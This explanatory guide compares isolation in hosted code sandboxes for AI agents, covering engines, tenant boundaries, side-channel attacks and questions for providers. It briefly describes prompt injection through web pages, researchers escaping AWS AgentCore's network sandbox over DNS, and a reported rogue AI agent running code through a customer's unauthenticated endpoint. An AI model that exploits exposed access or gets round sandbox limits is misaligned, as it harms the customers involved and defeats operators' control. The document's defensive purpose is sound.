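# Hosted code sandboxes for AI agents: what providers promise about isolation and how customers can check it

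## What hosted sandboxes for AI agents are and who sells them

A hosted sandbox is an isolated environment where a customer can run code on a provider's machines. The customer creates it through an API (a set of requests that one program can send to another). Most customers are companies that build AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. Few companies want to run the code an agent writes on the server that holds their customer database, so they run it in a sandbox instead.

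Startups began selling sandboxes for AI agents in 2023. By late 2026 the sellers included specialists such as E2B and Daytona, developer platforms such as Modal, Vercel and Fly.io, and large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google. A provider normally runs sandboxes for many customers, or tenants, on the same machines, and assures each of them that no other tenant's code can reach theirs. Both the engineering behind that assurance and the evidence for it vary a lot between providers.

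### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company offers a data-analysis assistant, and a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for sales by region. The language model generates twenty lines of Python. A model produces only text, so the company's application has to run the code somewhere.

To create a sandbox, the application sends the provider a request with a secret API key that identifies the company's account. On Fly.io, which sells its sandboxes under the name Sprites, one web request creates the sandbox and a second runs a command in it. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces both requests in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*. Most providers also offer a software library that wraps such requests. In the example from Modal's (2025) product announcement, a short Python program creates a sandbox, runs a command in it, reads the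 output and terminates the sandbox, with one line of code for each step.

The first request goes to the provider's control plane, the servers that create, schedule and delete sandboxes and check API keys. The control plane picks a host, which is a machine and its operating system, shared by several sandboxes. The engine then starts the sandbox on that host. Most arguments about isolation concern the engine, because it is the software that separates a sandbox from the host.

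Starting a sandbox from scratch is slow, so providers take shortcuts. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* shows a typical one. The customer uploads the application and instructions for installing it. AWS follows the instructions once, starts the application and saves a snapshot of the machine's memory and disk. Every later sandbox resumes from that snapshot with the application already running. AWS mentions briefly that these sandboxes all begin with the same memory. If a program generated a value meant to be unique or opened a network connection before the snapshot, it may need extra code to generate a new value or reconnect after resuming.

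Reported startup times for sandboxes depend on what is measured. Daytona advertises launches in under 90 milliseconds. The software company LogRocket measured the time from requesting a new sandbox to having run a command in it, and got 742 milliseconds for Daytona, 717 for E2B, 1,852 for Vercel and 2,437 for Modal. This doesn't disprove Daytona's figure, because LogRocket's measurement includes setup and network time, and LogRocket suspects that vendors time warm machines in the same region. Claims about isolation, like startup times, sometimes use one term for different things.

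After the code runs, the API returns its output to the application, which passes it to the model. If the output is an error message, the model may correct the code and send another command to the same sandbox. A data question might take two or three rounds. Coding agents run much longer. *Introducing Cloud Sandboxes*, Karia and Sekaran's announcement of Docker's own service, describes a dozen agents running for up to 21 hours each.

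Settings determine what happens to a sandbox when its work stops. According to E2B's *Sandbox lifecycle*, the customer gives each sandbox a timeout when creating it, can reset the timeout while the sandbox runs, and can kill the sandbox early. A sandbox can run continuously for up to one hour on E2B's basic plan and up to 24 hours on the next plan up. At the timeout, E2B kills the sandbox by default, but the customer can choose to pause it instead. Pausing saves the memory as well as the files, so running processes resume where they left off. AWS allows each sandbox a total of eight hours and can suspend it after a set idle period. Sprites go to sleep after 30 seconds without activity and keep their disks.

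E2B keeps a paused sandbox until the customer explicitly kills it. If the data-analysis company pauses a sandbox and forgets about it, a spreadsheet from March may still be in the provider's storage in December, along with any passwords the program had in memory when it was paused.

Fly.io prefers long-lived sandboxes. In a post that Willison quotes, its chief executive, Kurt Mackey, argues that throwaway sandboxes are obsolete because an agent has to rebuild its working environment for every task. A Sprite therefore keeps its state between sessions, much like a personal computer. It can save a checkpoint of its disk in about 300 milliseconds and restore it later. Fly.io's *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* describes a storage system that keeps the data in remote object storage, so that nothing depends on a particular host's local disk. This persistence is convenient, and Willison is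 enthusiastic about Sprites, though he discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work. However, anything a malicious package installs also persists into later sessions unless someone rolls the Sprite back.

### Why code from a model counts as untrusted

Programmers normally trust the code they deploy enough to let it use their passwords and databases. Modal built its older product, Functions, on that assumption, so a Function can read the customer's stored secrets, create storage volumes and call other Functions. Modal's sandboxes start without that access because, the company says, an agent may make a destructive mistake or a malicious user may steer it into doing something dangerous.

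This mistake can happen without anyone intending harm. A model that writes a script to clear out temporary files can get the path wrong, just as a person can. A colleague often reads a person's script before it runs, but the commercial point of an agent is that nobody has to. Willison writes that developers routinely run coding agents in a mode that skips every request for approval, because the agents are much more useful that way. In January 2026, he predicted that this habit would end in a disaster.

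Instructions can also reach the model from people who are neither its owner nor its user. An agent reads files, web pages and the output of other tools as text in the same stream as its owner's instructions. Sekaran and Selajev point out in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that the agent can then act on instructions nobody reviewed. When an attacker plants such instructions, for example by hiding a command in a web page that an agent may read, security engineers call it prompt injection.

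Sandboxes also run code that the model didn't write but that its output calls for. One of Modal's own demonstration programs takes a list of software packages from a model's answer and installs them in a fresh sandbox. This is a sensible use of a sandbox, but it means that strangers' code, picked by name in the model's answer, runs with whatever access the sandbox has.

Operators who can't know in advance what an agent's code will do have to choose limits that would hold even if an attacker had written it, even if they don't think the model is malicious. Providers are in the same position with their tenants. Modal, for example, gives new accounts $30 of free computing a month, and someone who wants to run hostile code can sign up for one.

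### How the market grew

E2B grew out of DevBook, its founders' interactive documentation service for software developers. By E2B's account, the founders took a two-week break in March 2023 to experiment with GPT-3.5, gave it tools to run code in DevBook's sandbox, and saw the demonstration spread online. Within days they dropped the agent to focus on the sandbox. They released their first software library in August 2023, and a year after the demonstration, customers were starting 40,000 sandboxes a month.

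Modal, which already rented out computing power for customers' own code, tested its sandboxes for about a year and made them generally available on 21 January 2025. Daytona used to sell large companies a system they installed themselves to give every programmer an identical working environment. It refocused on agents in December 2024 and announced the change in 2025. This change matters a little for isolation, because users of the old product worked for the company that had installed it, whereas a hosted service has to keep strangers apart. The Information later reported that Daytona had raised $24 million in a round led by FirstMark Capital.

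The developer platforms Vercel and Cloudflare followed in 2025, both releasing tools for running code in a sandbox on the same day (Willison, 2025). Fly.io launched Sprites on 9 January 2026. Vercel announced the general availability of its Sandboxes on 2 February 2026 (Narvas, 2026), and Cloudflare announced the same for its Containers and Sandboxes on 13 April (Cloudflare, 2026).

Large cloud providers also sell sandboxes for AI agents. AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs on 22 June 2026 to run code generated by users or AI models. *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (InfoQ, 2026) lists competing services, including Microsoft's Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions and Google's GKE Agent Sandbox, which runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Google announced a public preview of a second product, Cloud Run sandboxes,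 on 9 July in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026).

Google's newer product, the Cloud Run sandbox, starts inside a server instance that the customer already rents, so it costs nothing extra. Its closest neighbour is the customer's own application, which launched it, whereas at most other providers the closest neighbour may be another company's sandbox.

Docker (2026) opened its first hosted sandboxes on 26 August, as part of its Agentic Platform. On 24 September it released Cloud Sandboxes, which run the sandbox it already offered for laptops on machines that Docker manages. A single command copies a project's files from one to the other.

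The companies' own usage figures have grown quickly. E2B counted its billionth sandbox on 3 June 2026, more than three years after the first demonstration. It passed two billion in October and gave the total as more than three billion by late November. Modal's *Best Sandbox Infrastructure for Multi-Tenant AI Apps in 2026* also puts Modal's total at three billion, as of October. (The same article credits E2B with one billion, which was out of date by then.)

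E2B's older figures are hard to reconcile, so a reader might decide not to rely on these numbers for anything precise.

In July 2025, E2B mentioned hundreds of millions of sandboxes in *We Raised $21M to Give Fortune 100 Cloud for AI Agents*, while its timeline shows monthly volume passing 15 million at some point in 2025. Seven months at 15 million would total 105 million, so either monthly volume was far higher for part of that period or the two figures count different things. Neither E2B nor Modal defines what its current total counts, so it is unclear whether a paused sandbox counts again when it resumes.

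A large total is also weak evidence of how well the isolation has held, because much of the usage comes from customers who aren't trying to attack anyone. Ivan Burazin, Daytona's chief executive, told the podcast Latent Space that reinforcement learning and similar workloads had grown from nothing to roughly half of Daytona's usage. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks repeatedly and scoring the attempts, each of which may need its own sandbox. Daytona, which sells sandboxes, has estimated that at least 164 trillion a year will run within three years, or more than fifty a day for every person on Earth.

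### Four layers between a program and the host

Every operating system has a kernel, the central program that controls memory, disks and network hardware. Other programs cannot access these directly, so they use requests to the kernel, called system calls, to do things like open a file or send data. The host's kernel manages the memory and files of every sandbox on the machine, so an attacker who takes control of it can generally reach all of them.

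A sandbox is a stack of up to four layers. The program is at the top. Below it there may be a guest kernel that serves only this sandbox. The engine is next, and the host kernel is at the bottom. The main classes of engine differ in how they fill the two middle layers.

| Class | Guest kernel | Engine | What an attacker must break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | None | A tool such as runc, which sets up a restricted view of the host | The host kernel, through any system call open to the container, or the tool itself |
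| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The same program | The substitute kernel, then the host kernel through a short list of calls |
| MicroVM | A complete Linux kernel | A small virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker, with the processor's virtualization features | Usually the guest kernel, then the monitor or the host's virtualization code |
| Full virtual machine | A complete kernel, for any operating system | A larger monitor that emulates more devices | The same as for a microVM, with more device code open to attack |

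A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has a restricted view of the system. Linux features called namespaces give it a private view of files, processes and network, and cgroups limit its share of memory and processor time. Containers start fast and add little overhead because the program calls the host kernel directly. That direct access is also a weakness, because it leaves the program, in the words of gVisor's developers, "only one system call away from host compromise".

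They are describing a rival approach, and an operator can harden a container considerably by blocking the system calls it doesn't need. An engineer can work out which calls a web server needs, but an agent may compile a program and later start a database. A provider of general-purpose sandboxes therefore has to leave most calls open, which is when filters help least.

gVisor, an open-source engine, puts a second kernel in the way. This component, the Sentry, answers the program's system calls itself. When a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and replies, and the host kernel never hears of the request. Other calls do lead the Sentry to make calls of its own to the host, but it never simply passes one through. Modal, which offers gVisor among its engines, puts the number of host calls open to the Sentry at roughly 68. An attacker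 has to find a flaw in the Sentry first and then a flaw in the host kernel that those few calls can trigger. The two kernels share no code, so one bug should not open both. The Sentry's developers also wrote it in Go, a language that rules out many common memory errors. The price is speed in programs that make many system calls, and some Linux features are missing because nobody has rebuilt them in the Sentry.

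In a virtual machine, the processor itself confines the guest, which has its own complete kernel, and returns control to the host only on particular events. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, runs the machine and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few of these imitation devices, built to start quickly. An attacker usually begins by taking control of the guest kernel, which is easy in the many sandboxes that give the code administrator rights. E2B states in its material for large customers that a kernel exploit inside the sandbox still needs an escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, to reach the host. An attacker could also use a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. After breaking the monitor, an attacker may still need another flaw, depending on how tightly the provider has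 confined the monitor's own process.

Full virtual machines have the same isolation boundary as microVMs but support more hardware and operating systems. To do this they emulate more devices, and each one adds code that an attacker can search for flaws. AWS says full virtual machines take minutes to start, which explains why providers of short-lived sandboxes prefer microVMs.

AWS describes its microVMs as having "no shared kernel and no shared resources between users". This is a fair description of guest kernels, but "no shared resources" goes too far if it includes the hardware, because virtual machines on one host normally share a processor and its caches. Attackers can sometimes infer another program's data from the timing of these shared parts, a leak known as a side channel. gVisor's developers say that neither their engine nor virtual machines prevent this. Fixes have to come from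 the host kernel or the hardware.

Providers also combine isolation engines, running one inside another. A Docker sandbox, for example, is a microVM in which the agent can run containers. Code that escapes from one of those containers reaches the guest kernel but is still inside the microVM, whereas code that escapes from a container running directly on a shared host reaches the host itself. A product that "uses containers" could have either arrangement, so customers need to know which one it has.

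### A product is more than its engine

Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust got around the network restrictions in AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, according to LogRocket's summary of their work. They did so without breaking Firecracker, which AgentCore is built on. AgentCore's "Sandbox" mode was supposed to block all outside access, but it let code look up internet names through DNS, the system that turns names into addresses. A lookup can carry data out in the name and bring commands back in the answer, and the researchers used this to build a working control channel. The code interpreter also had overly broad permissions in the customer's AWS account, which let the researchers read stored files containing personal data and credentials. AWS first said the behaviour was intended, then closed the DNS channel on 15 April 2026.

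So two products can have the same engine and expose their customers to quite different risks. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, data protection, control over the agent's actions, and monitoring. The engine belongs mainly to the first. Google's Cloud Run sandboxes, for example, also have protections in other layers. By default, they have no outbound network access, cannot read the application's environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), and write their changes to a temporary layer that disappears afterwards. A customer can loosen the network rule with a setting, without changing the engine.

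The product also includes updates. When an engine's developers fix a flaw, each host keeps the flaw until the provider installs the new version. An attack can also happen before the engine starts. gVisor's developers give the example that containerd, the software that launches containers on a host, could have a flaw that causes it to start a container without gVisor.

The control plane checks which API key may open which sandbox. An error in that check could connect one tenant to another tenant's sandbox even if no code escapes and every kernel on the host works correctly. This risk can remain when the sandboxes run in the customer's own cloud account. E2B offers large customers this arrangement, known as bring your own cloud, on AWS and Google Cloud, but E2B still operates the control plane.

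## Decide what must be kept apart and from whom

A provider that calls its sandboxes isolated may be talking about any of at least seven boundaries. Each can fail while the others hold.

| What has to stay apart | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| A sandbox and its host | Code exploits a flaw in the host kernel and takes over the machine |
| One tenant and another | A program works out a password in another company's sandbox from the timing of a shared processor cache |
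| Two end users of the same customer | The customer's application hands Bob a sandbox that still holds Alice's spreadsheet |
| A sandbox and the control plane | Code finds the account's API key among its environment variables and opens every sandbox in the account |
| A sandbox and the network | Code uploads a customer list to an outside server |
| One session and the next | A malicious package from Monday's session runs again on Tuesday |
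| Customer data and the provider's staff | A support engineer opens the saved memory of a paused sandbox |

BeyondTrust's researchers, for example, got data out of AgentCore by crossing the network boundary, without breaking the microVM. Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access* gives the general rule that "compute isolation does not imply network isolation". Dreadnode's platform runs its customers' agents in E2B sandboxes. According to Dreadnode, Firecracker keeps each sandbox's memory, processes and files separate, but E2B gives a public address to any web server that an agent starts inside a sandbox, and by default anyone who knows the address can send the server requests.

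Few buyers need all seven boundaries to be equally strong. A firm whose own engineers run coding agents knows all its users, so it can worry less about keeping them apart from each other and more about what an agent might send out. A public service that runs code for anyone who signs up should assume that some of its users will attack others.

The provider's staff are the hardest to keep out, because whoever controls a host can normally read the virtual machines on it. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS designed its Nitro servers for "zero operator access" to customer data. AMD sells processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory to keep the host from reading it, but The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reports that two attacks from November 2026, Mior and Skyfall, let a malicious host read it anyway.

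### End users inside one account

The data-analysis company from the earlier example might have five thousand users but only one account with its sandbox provider, so the provider treats them all as one customer. If the company's application mixes up two users' sandboxes, the provider has still kept every promise it made about keeping customers apart.

The simplest defence is to give each user a new, separate sandbox for every session. According to E2B's *Security and compliance*, every sandbox has its own microVM and kernel, so two users of one company can have the same technical separation as two companies. Passing one running sandbox from user to user saves perhaps a second of startup, but the application then has to find and remove whatever the last user left, including files, background processes and saved passwords.

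Separate sandboxes help little if the code inside them can get the account's API key. Dreadnode keeps its E2B key on its own servers, so code in one sandbox can't use E2B's API to list or control the others. Before acting on a user's request to a sandbox, Dreadnode checks the user's organization, workspace access and ownership of that sandbox. Only this check stops users from acting on each other's sandboxes through Dreadnode, so an error in it would expose one user to another without any fault at E2B.

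Daytona's *Isolation* describes a setting, `subpath`, that lets each sandbox mount one user's folder from a shared volume. The application supplies the folder's name, so it must not let a user influence that name.

Daytona can also issue restricted API keys, which it suggests customers give to their own tenants. Its example request for such a key lists the kinds of operation, writing and deleting sandboxes, but nothing in it ties the key to particular sandboxes. A customer who plans to rely on these keys should create one for each of two users and try to delete one user's sandbox with the other's key.

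### Five questions for a provider's sentence

A sentence about isolation becomes checkable once a buyer can answer these questions about it:

1. Which two things does the provider keep apart?
2. What mechanism does it use?
3. Does the customer get this by default, or only on request?
4. Which attacker does the provider have in mind?
5. What evidence does it offer?

Providers' promises about isolation most often leave out what kind of attacker the isolation is meant to stop. A limit that stops a clumsy script may not stop someone with a kernel exploit, and a limit that stops the exploit may not stop someone who infers data by measuring a shared cache.

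E2B promises, "Sandboxes never share a kernel, a filesystem, or memory with another customer's sandboxes." This is much better than "secure by design" because it specifies which resources are kept apart and from whom. E2B does this by running each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM, and words like "every" and "never" mean that nobody has to switch this isolation on.

E2B's claim about the kernel is true only of the guest kernel, because sandboxes on the same host still depend on the same host kernel. E2B also doesn't mention the shared processor. It says the boundary makes untrusted code safe to run, so it has hostile code in mind, but it doesn't say whether that includes code that exploits timing.

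Elsewhere on the same page, E2B says one customer's code cannot "read or reach" another's. "Reach" is too strong, given the public addresses that Dreadnode describes. If one customer's agent starts a web server without a password, code in another customer's sandbox can send it requests, as can anyone else on the internet.

E2B offers a SOC 2 audit report and a penetration test report as evidence. In a penetration test, hired testers attack the system. Buyers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read either report, and E2B points out that a SOC 2 audit doesn't certify a product.

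A buyer could therefore ask E2B:

- Do different customers' microVMs run on the same host, and can they use the same processor core at the same time?
- Did the penetration testers try to read one tenant's data from another tenant's sandbox?
- Does the boundary cover leaks through shared hardware, and which host settings prevent them?

Daytona promises that code in a sandbox "cannot read another sandbox's filesystem or memory". This promise covers any two sandboxes, including two that belong to the same customer, so it is broader than E2B's. It doesn't mention kernels, though, and how Daytona isolates a sandbox depends on which class the customer picks. Virtual machine sandboxes have their own kernels. Standard containers have private namespaces and resource limits, and GPU sandboxes are containers with a graphics processor that no other sandbox uses at the same time.

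The same promise of isolation can refer to hardware virtualization or to separation by the host's own kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed Daytona on their own server with its default settings. Inside the container they saw the host's exact kernel version, and they found no filter on system calls. A program in such a container can try any published exploit for a kernel vulnerability that the host hasn't patched. Their result applies to the self-hosted version. Daytona may set up its own machines differently, so customers have good reason to ask how it isolates sandboxes there.

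The type of interference also matters, because a sandbox that can't read another's data might still slow it down or crash it. Daytona deals with part of this by setting hard limits on each sandbox's processor time, memory and disk.

The protection applies by default, but a customer can weaken it. Linked sandboxes run on the same host and share a network, and two sandboxes that mount the same folder can presumably read the same files. Daytona restricts outbound traffic on its two lowest account tiers and leaves it open on the third and above. Daytona doesn't say what kind of attacker it is defending against, and its page contains instructions and code samples but no test results. Its promise is plausible against a program that uses ordinary file operations, but it is much weaker for containers than for virtual machines if the program has a working kernel exploit.

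### How data leaks through a shared processor

Neither company's sentence covers side channels such as cache timing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* illustrates the principle with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The program never reveals the password, but a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can work out the password letter by letter.

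Processors give away data in a similar manner. The details differ from attack to attack, but many follow this course:

1. The provider puts two tenants on one processor. Their sandboxes run at the same moment on the two threads of a core, or take turns on it.
2. The attacker's code trains the branch predictor, a part of the processor that guesses what a program will do next so that the work can start early.
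3. The processor guesses wrong. For an instant it works with data that the attacker has no right to read.
4. The processor notices the error and discards the results. By then the work has brought some memory into the cache, and the secret data determined which memory.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read various memory locations. Those in the cache take a few nanoseconds less, which reveals a small piece of the secret.

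*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* compares a processor that guesses wrong to a hiker who takes the wrong fork, turns back and leaves footprints in the mud. Spectre is a family of attacks, first reported in 2018, that mislead the part of the processor that makes these guesses. The attacker's program never successfully makes a forbidden read, so ordinary monitoring has little to detect.

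In an early test, Firecracker's microVMs added almost no protection against published attack programs beyond that of ordinary processes. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, ran the programs on a server with an Intel Skylake processor, both between ordinary processes and between two microVMs. With AWS's recommended host settings in place, one Spectre variant still leaked data between microVMs, even when the two took turns on a single processor thread.

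A variant of the Medusa attack, which reads data from a small buffer inside the core, worked between microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same machine. The researchers suspect the cause is how virtual machines translate memory addresses. A Linux setting on the host stopped the attack. AWS did not include that setting in its recommendations, although most versions of Linux turn it on by default.

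The researchers ran these attacks in a laboratory against victim programs written for the tests. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, they also switched off the randomization that normally makes data harder to find in memory. AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services, but it agreed that Firecracker alone doesn't prevent such leaks and planned to update its recommendations. The researchers got the same results with both Firecracker versions they tested, which are now old. This suggests that the host's processor and kernel settings matter more here than the Firecracker version.

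### Attacks on public clouds since 2025

For years, researchers had shown such leaks mainly in laboratories. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues carried out a realistic attack on commercial clouds. They disclosed it in August 2025 as L1TF Reloaded. The attack starts from a flaw found in 2018. On Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, a virtual machine can pick any physical address on the host and briefly work with the data stored there, if the data is in the core's level-1 cache.

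Cloud providers had responded by clearing that cache at certain points before resuming a virtual machine, and by not running different customers on the same core at the same time. But the host's kernel still has to run on the same cores as its guests. The attackers used one thread of a core to send requests that made the kernel load memory they chose into the cache, and used the old flaw on the other thread to read it.

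The researchers rented machines from Google and AWS through the usual customer interface, with both companies' permission, and attacked only their own virtual machines. On Google's N1 machines, they recovered a web server's private encryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine in 25 of 28 runs, after 14 hours on average. When they added other virtual machines that kept the memory, disks and network busy, all ten runs succeeded.

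On AWS's C5 machines, the researchers got only harmless data about the host, because AWS removes customers' memory from the host kernel's address space. Saidi told AWS customers in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that they didn't need to do anything. Google paid the researchers $151,515, according to SecurityWeek. Both clouds have since installed a fix to the Linux kernel, and Google has added a broader defence on its affected processors.

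E2B runs its managed sandboxes on Google Cloud but doesn't state on its security page which machine types it rents, so a customer can't tell from that page whether their sandboxes ever ran on an affected processor.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published another attack, VMScape. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that it affects all AMD Zen processors and some older Intel ones, and can expose encryption keys. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) describes the target as the part of a virtual machine system that runs as an ordinary Linux program, such as QEMU, and says existing defences can deal with the attack. Firecracker is also a program of this kind, so a provider that uses it should be able to say whether its hosts have the fix.

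In August 2026, Schwarzl and Pedersen described an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small JavaScript programs called Workers. On Cloudflare's production machines, they read a login token from another Worker at up to 12 bits a second. That Worker was their own, and they could easily get it into the same process as the attacking one, because Cloudflare usually starts a Worker in the same process as the Worker that calls it.

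Workers is a separate product from Cloudflare's Sandboxes, and it isolates tenants much less strongly than a microVM does because thousands of them can share a single process. Cloudflare has since added hardware protection for each program's memory. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years.

That is only mildly reassuring, because these attacks are hard to detect. Hertogh and colleagues worked on Google's and AWS's machines for several months, and neither company's monitoring detected them.

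### Hidden host settings and dedicated hosts

Most of the defences are settings on the host. Firecracker's documentation, as Weissman and colleagues summarize it, tells operators to switch off the second thread on each core and to stop Linux from merging identical memory pages to save space. It also lists several Spectre defences. The operator also has to install processor updates. A customer inside a microVM can't do any of this. Taken literally, E2B's statement that customers never share memory is true only if page merging is off.

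An expert can infer some of the settings from inside. By timing their own programs, Hertogh and colleagues worked out that both clouds left the second thread on and cleared the level-1 cache only some of the time. They also found a defence at Google that cut the accuracy of their readings from about 95% to 50%, which Google wouldn't explain. Most customers can't do such work, and E2B's terms require written consent before anyone tests its systems. The engine comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov doesn't help them either, because it explicitly excludes side channels and isolation between tenants.

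AWS publishes more than most providers about its ordinary virtual machines, called EC2 instances. A standard instance keeps its own processor cores for as long as it runs. Cheaper "burstable" instances may take turns on a core, and AWS clears the core's internal state between turns. Some smaller instances also share the processor's level-3 cache, its largest, with other instances on the same server.

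AWS's rules about CPU cores separate one AWS customer from another. A sandbox provider that rents an EC2 instance is a single customer, however many tenants it runs there, so the rules don't separate those tenants from each other. The provider has to do that with its own settings.

The most direct remedy is a dedicated host, a physical machine that a cloud reserves for one customer at a time. Other customers can't run code on it, so they can't measure its caches. But AWS and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that their dedicated and shared machines use the same hardware and software and differ only in whose virtual machines they run. The researchers ran their whole attack on dedicated hosts, between virtual machines they had rented themselves. A company that runs Alice's and Bob's sandboxes on the same dedicated host has much the same arrangement.

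A dedicated host may be dedicated to the sandbox provider rather than to a single tenant. If a provider rents a dedicated machine from Google and puts forty tenants on it, those tenants are protected from Google's other customers but not from each other. A tenant that also wants isolation from the provider's other tenants needs a host that runs only its own sandboxes, either from the provider or in its own cloud account.

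Whether this is worth the extra cost depends largely on what a sandbox holds and for how long. In the Google runs, the attackers spent about 11 of the 14 hours preparing and the last three or so finding the victim and reading its key. An attack that slow is less of a threat to a sandbox that runs for two minutes and holds one spreadsheet than to an agent that works all day with a production database password in memory. The agent's owner has a reason to pay for a dedicated host, although keeping the password out of the sandbox would be cheaper and would also protect the password if the agent went wrong.

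## Find out what separates customers at E2B, Modal and Daytona

A dedicated host costs extra, so a customer should first know what separates tenants on a shared one. E2B separates them the same way for every sandbox. Modal has two kinds of sandbox and Daytona has four, and which kind a customer gets depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. A buyer will therefore learn more by asking what the provider starts when a particular line of code requests a sandbox than by asking about the company in general.

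### E2B: one design for every sandbox

As of early December 2026, E2B lists no alternative to its Firecracker microVMs, so customers can't pick weaker isolation by mistake or choose something stronger. A customer who wants more separation than a microVM on a shared host needs a different arrangement, such as having E2B run the sandboxes in the customer's own cloud account.

E2B's security page doesn't specify whether the company rents physical or virtual machines from Google Cloud, which affects how far an escape would get. On a rented virtual machine, code that broke out of Firecracker would still be inside Google's boundary, so Google's other customers would be safe from it. E2B's other customers might not be, because their sandboxes could be running on the same rented machine.

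E2B stores the memory and files of paused sandboxes, so these also have to be kept separate between customers. Google encrypts that storage by default, and E2B adds no encryption of its own and holds no keys. Google's encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does little to separate E2B's customers from each other, because Google's storage decrypts data for any request that E2B's systems are authorized to make. E2B's own permission checks therefore have to stop one customer from resuming another's paused sandbox.

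The weak point in E2B's account is the Firecracker version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read the version pinned in E2B's published code, but they called the version on the hosted service "opaque".

### Modal: gVisor unless something changes

Modal offers two engines, which it calls runtimes. One is gVisor and the other is a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, according to Modal's guide *Sandboxes*, which already describes behaviour introduced on 1 December 2026. The customer can choose between them with the `runtime` setting, or leave it unset and let Modal choose.

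The guide gives no rule for that choice. Modal introduced the setting on 28 September 2026, in version 1.6.0 of its Python library. In the entry for that version in its *Python SDK Release Notes*, Modal lists gVisor as the default and warns that this may change. Later entries, up to 1 December, announce no change. A sandbox created without the setting therefore probably still runs on gVisor, but Modal hasn't committed to that.

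A company that has told its customers "we run your code in gVisor" should set `runtime="gvisor"` explicitly. Otherwise, Modal could change the isolation boundary without any change to the company's code. Modal has already made a similar change to another part of the product. Version 1.6.0 also moved sandboxes to a new backend, and Modal told customers they didn't need to change their code.

The virtual machine option is new. Modal's *Product updates* announced it in June 2026 as an alpha, an early test release. That month's version of Modal's *VM Sandboxes* limited it to workspaces Modal had approved. Later, the storage company MinIO called it a beta in *Modal VM Sandbox*, its instructions for using its product on Modal. Modal's current guide presents the virtual machine alongside gVisor, without an alpha or beta label or any mention of approval.

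Modal recommends the virtual machine for programs that expect a complete Linux system, including Docker, which works on gVisor only with special treatment. Customers can also mount unusual file systems, start systemd (the program that manages services on most Linux machines) and load eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel. Most workloads get faster file access too.

A later version of Modal's *VM Sandboxes* lists what a customer gives up:

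- GPUs don't work in the virtual machine.
- The sandbox gets a fixed amount of memory, 1 GiB unless the customer requests more, whereas a gVisor sandbox can temporarily exceed its request.
- The customer can't reload shared storage volumes while the sandbox runs.
- Only customers whom Modal has enabled can save a snapshot of the machine's memory.
- The root file system can't exceed 512 GiB.

Modal wrote this list while the option still had an experimental switch, so it may have lifted some of the limits since. The GPU limit still applies, according to the current guide. The June version listed a problem with programs such as `sudo`, which was gone by the time Modal wrote this list.

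Modal also turns off nested virtualization by default, so code in the sandbox can't start its own virtual machines. This is a sensible default for a shared host. By contrast, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that ordinary code in a sandbox run by Arrakis, a product that operators install themselves, could open a working interface to KVM. They concluded that this gave an attacker considerably more kernel code to attack.

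It's unclear whether Modal's virtual machine isolates tenants better than its gVisor runtime. Modal doesn't rank the two, and says gVisor provides strong isolation. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried 14 operations that known kernel exploits and container escapes depend on. gVisor allowed five, the fewest of any product they tested, and E2B's microVM allowed seven. In both products, these operations first reach a kernel that serves only that sandbox, so we can't tell from these counts which one protects other tenants better.

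One practical reason to stay with gVisor is that customers can look up its published flaws and read its code. They can't do this for the virtual machine monitor that runs Modal's virtual machines, because Modal's guide doesn't name it. Anyone who needs the virtual machine should ask Modal for the monitor's name and version.

Modal's statements about other tenants are less specific than E2B's, which say outright what customers never share. Modal says it runs automated test applications that "continuously check for network and application isolation" and hires outside firms for penetration tests. Continuous testing is a good sign, but Modal doesn't say here which boundary the tests try to cross. Modal's *Best microVM Sandboxes for AI Code Execution in 2026* describes both runtimes only as designed to keep workloads away from hosts and other tenants. Modal also lets customers pin their work to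 a region, but its sandbox guide doesn't name the company that owns the machines there.

A tenant boundary can do little about a customer's own mistake, as a case from July 2026 shows. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that one customer had published an address where anyone could run code in that customer's sandboxes without logging in. A rogue AI agent used the address to run code there. In the same statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Bubna said that nobody had compromised Modal's platform or its isolation, which would mean that the boundary between customers held.

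Modal's guide also describes keeping a pool of running sandboxes and reusing them as tasks arrive, which is fine when all the tasks belong to one person. For applications with many users, Modal suggests separating them by tenant or session.

### Daytona: a container unless the customer asks for more

Daytona's four sandbox classes are containers, Linux virtual machines, Windows virtual machines and GPU sandboxes. According to Daytona's *Sandboxes*, the default is a Linux container, so a plain `daytona.create()` starts one.

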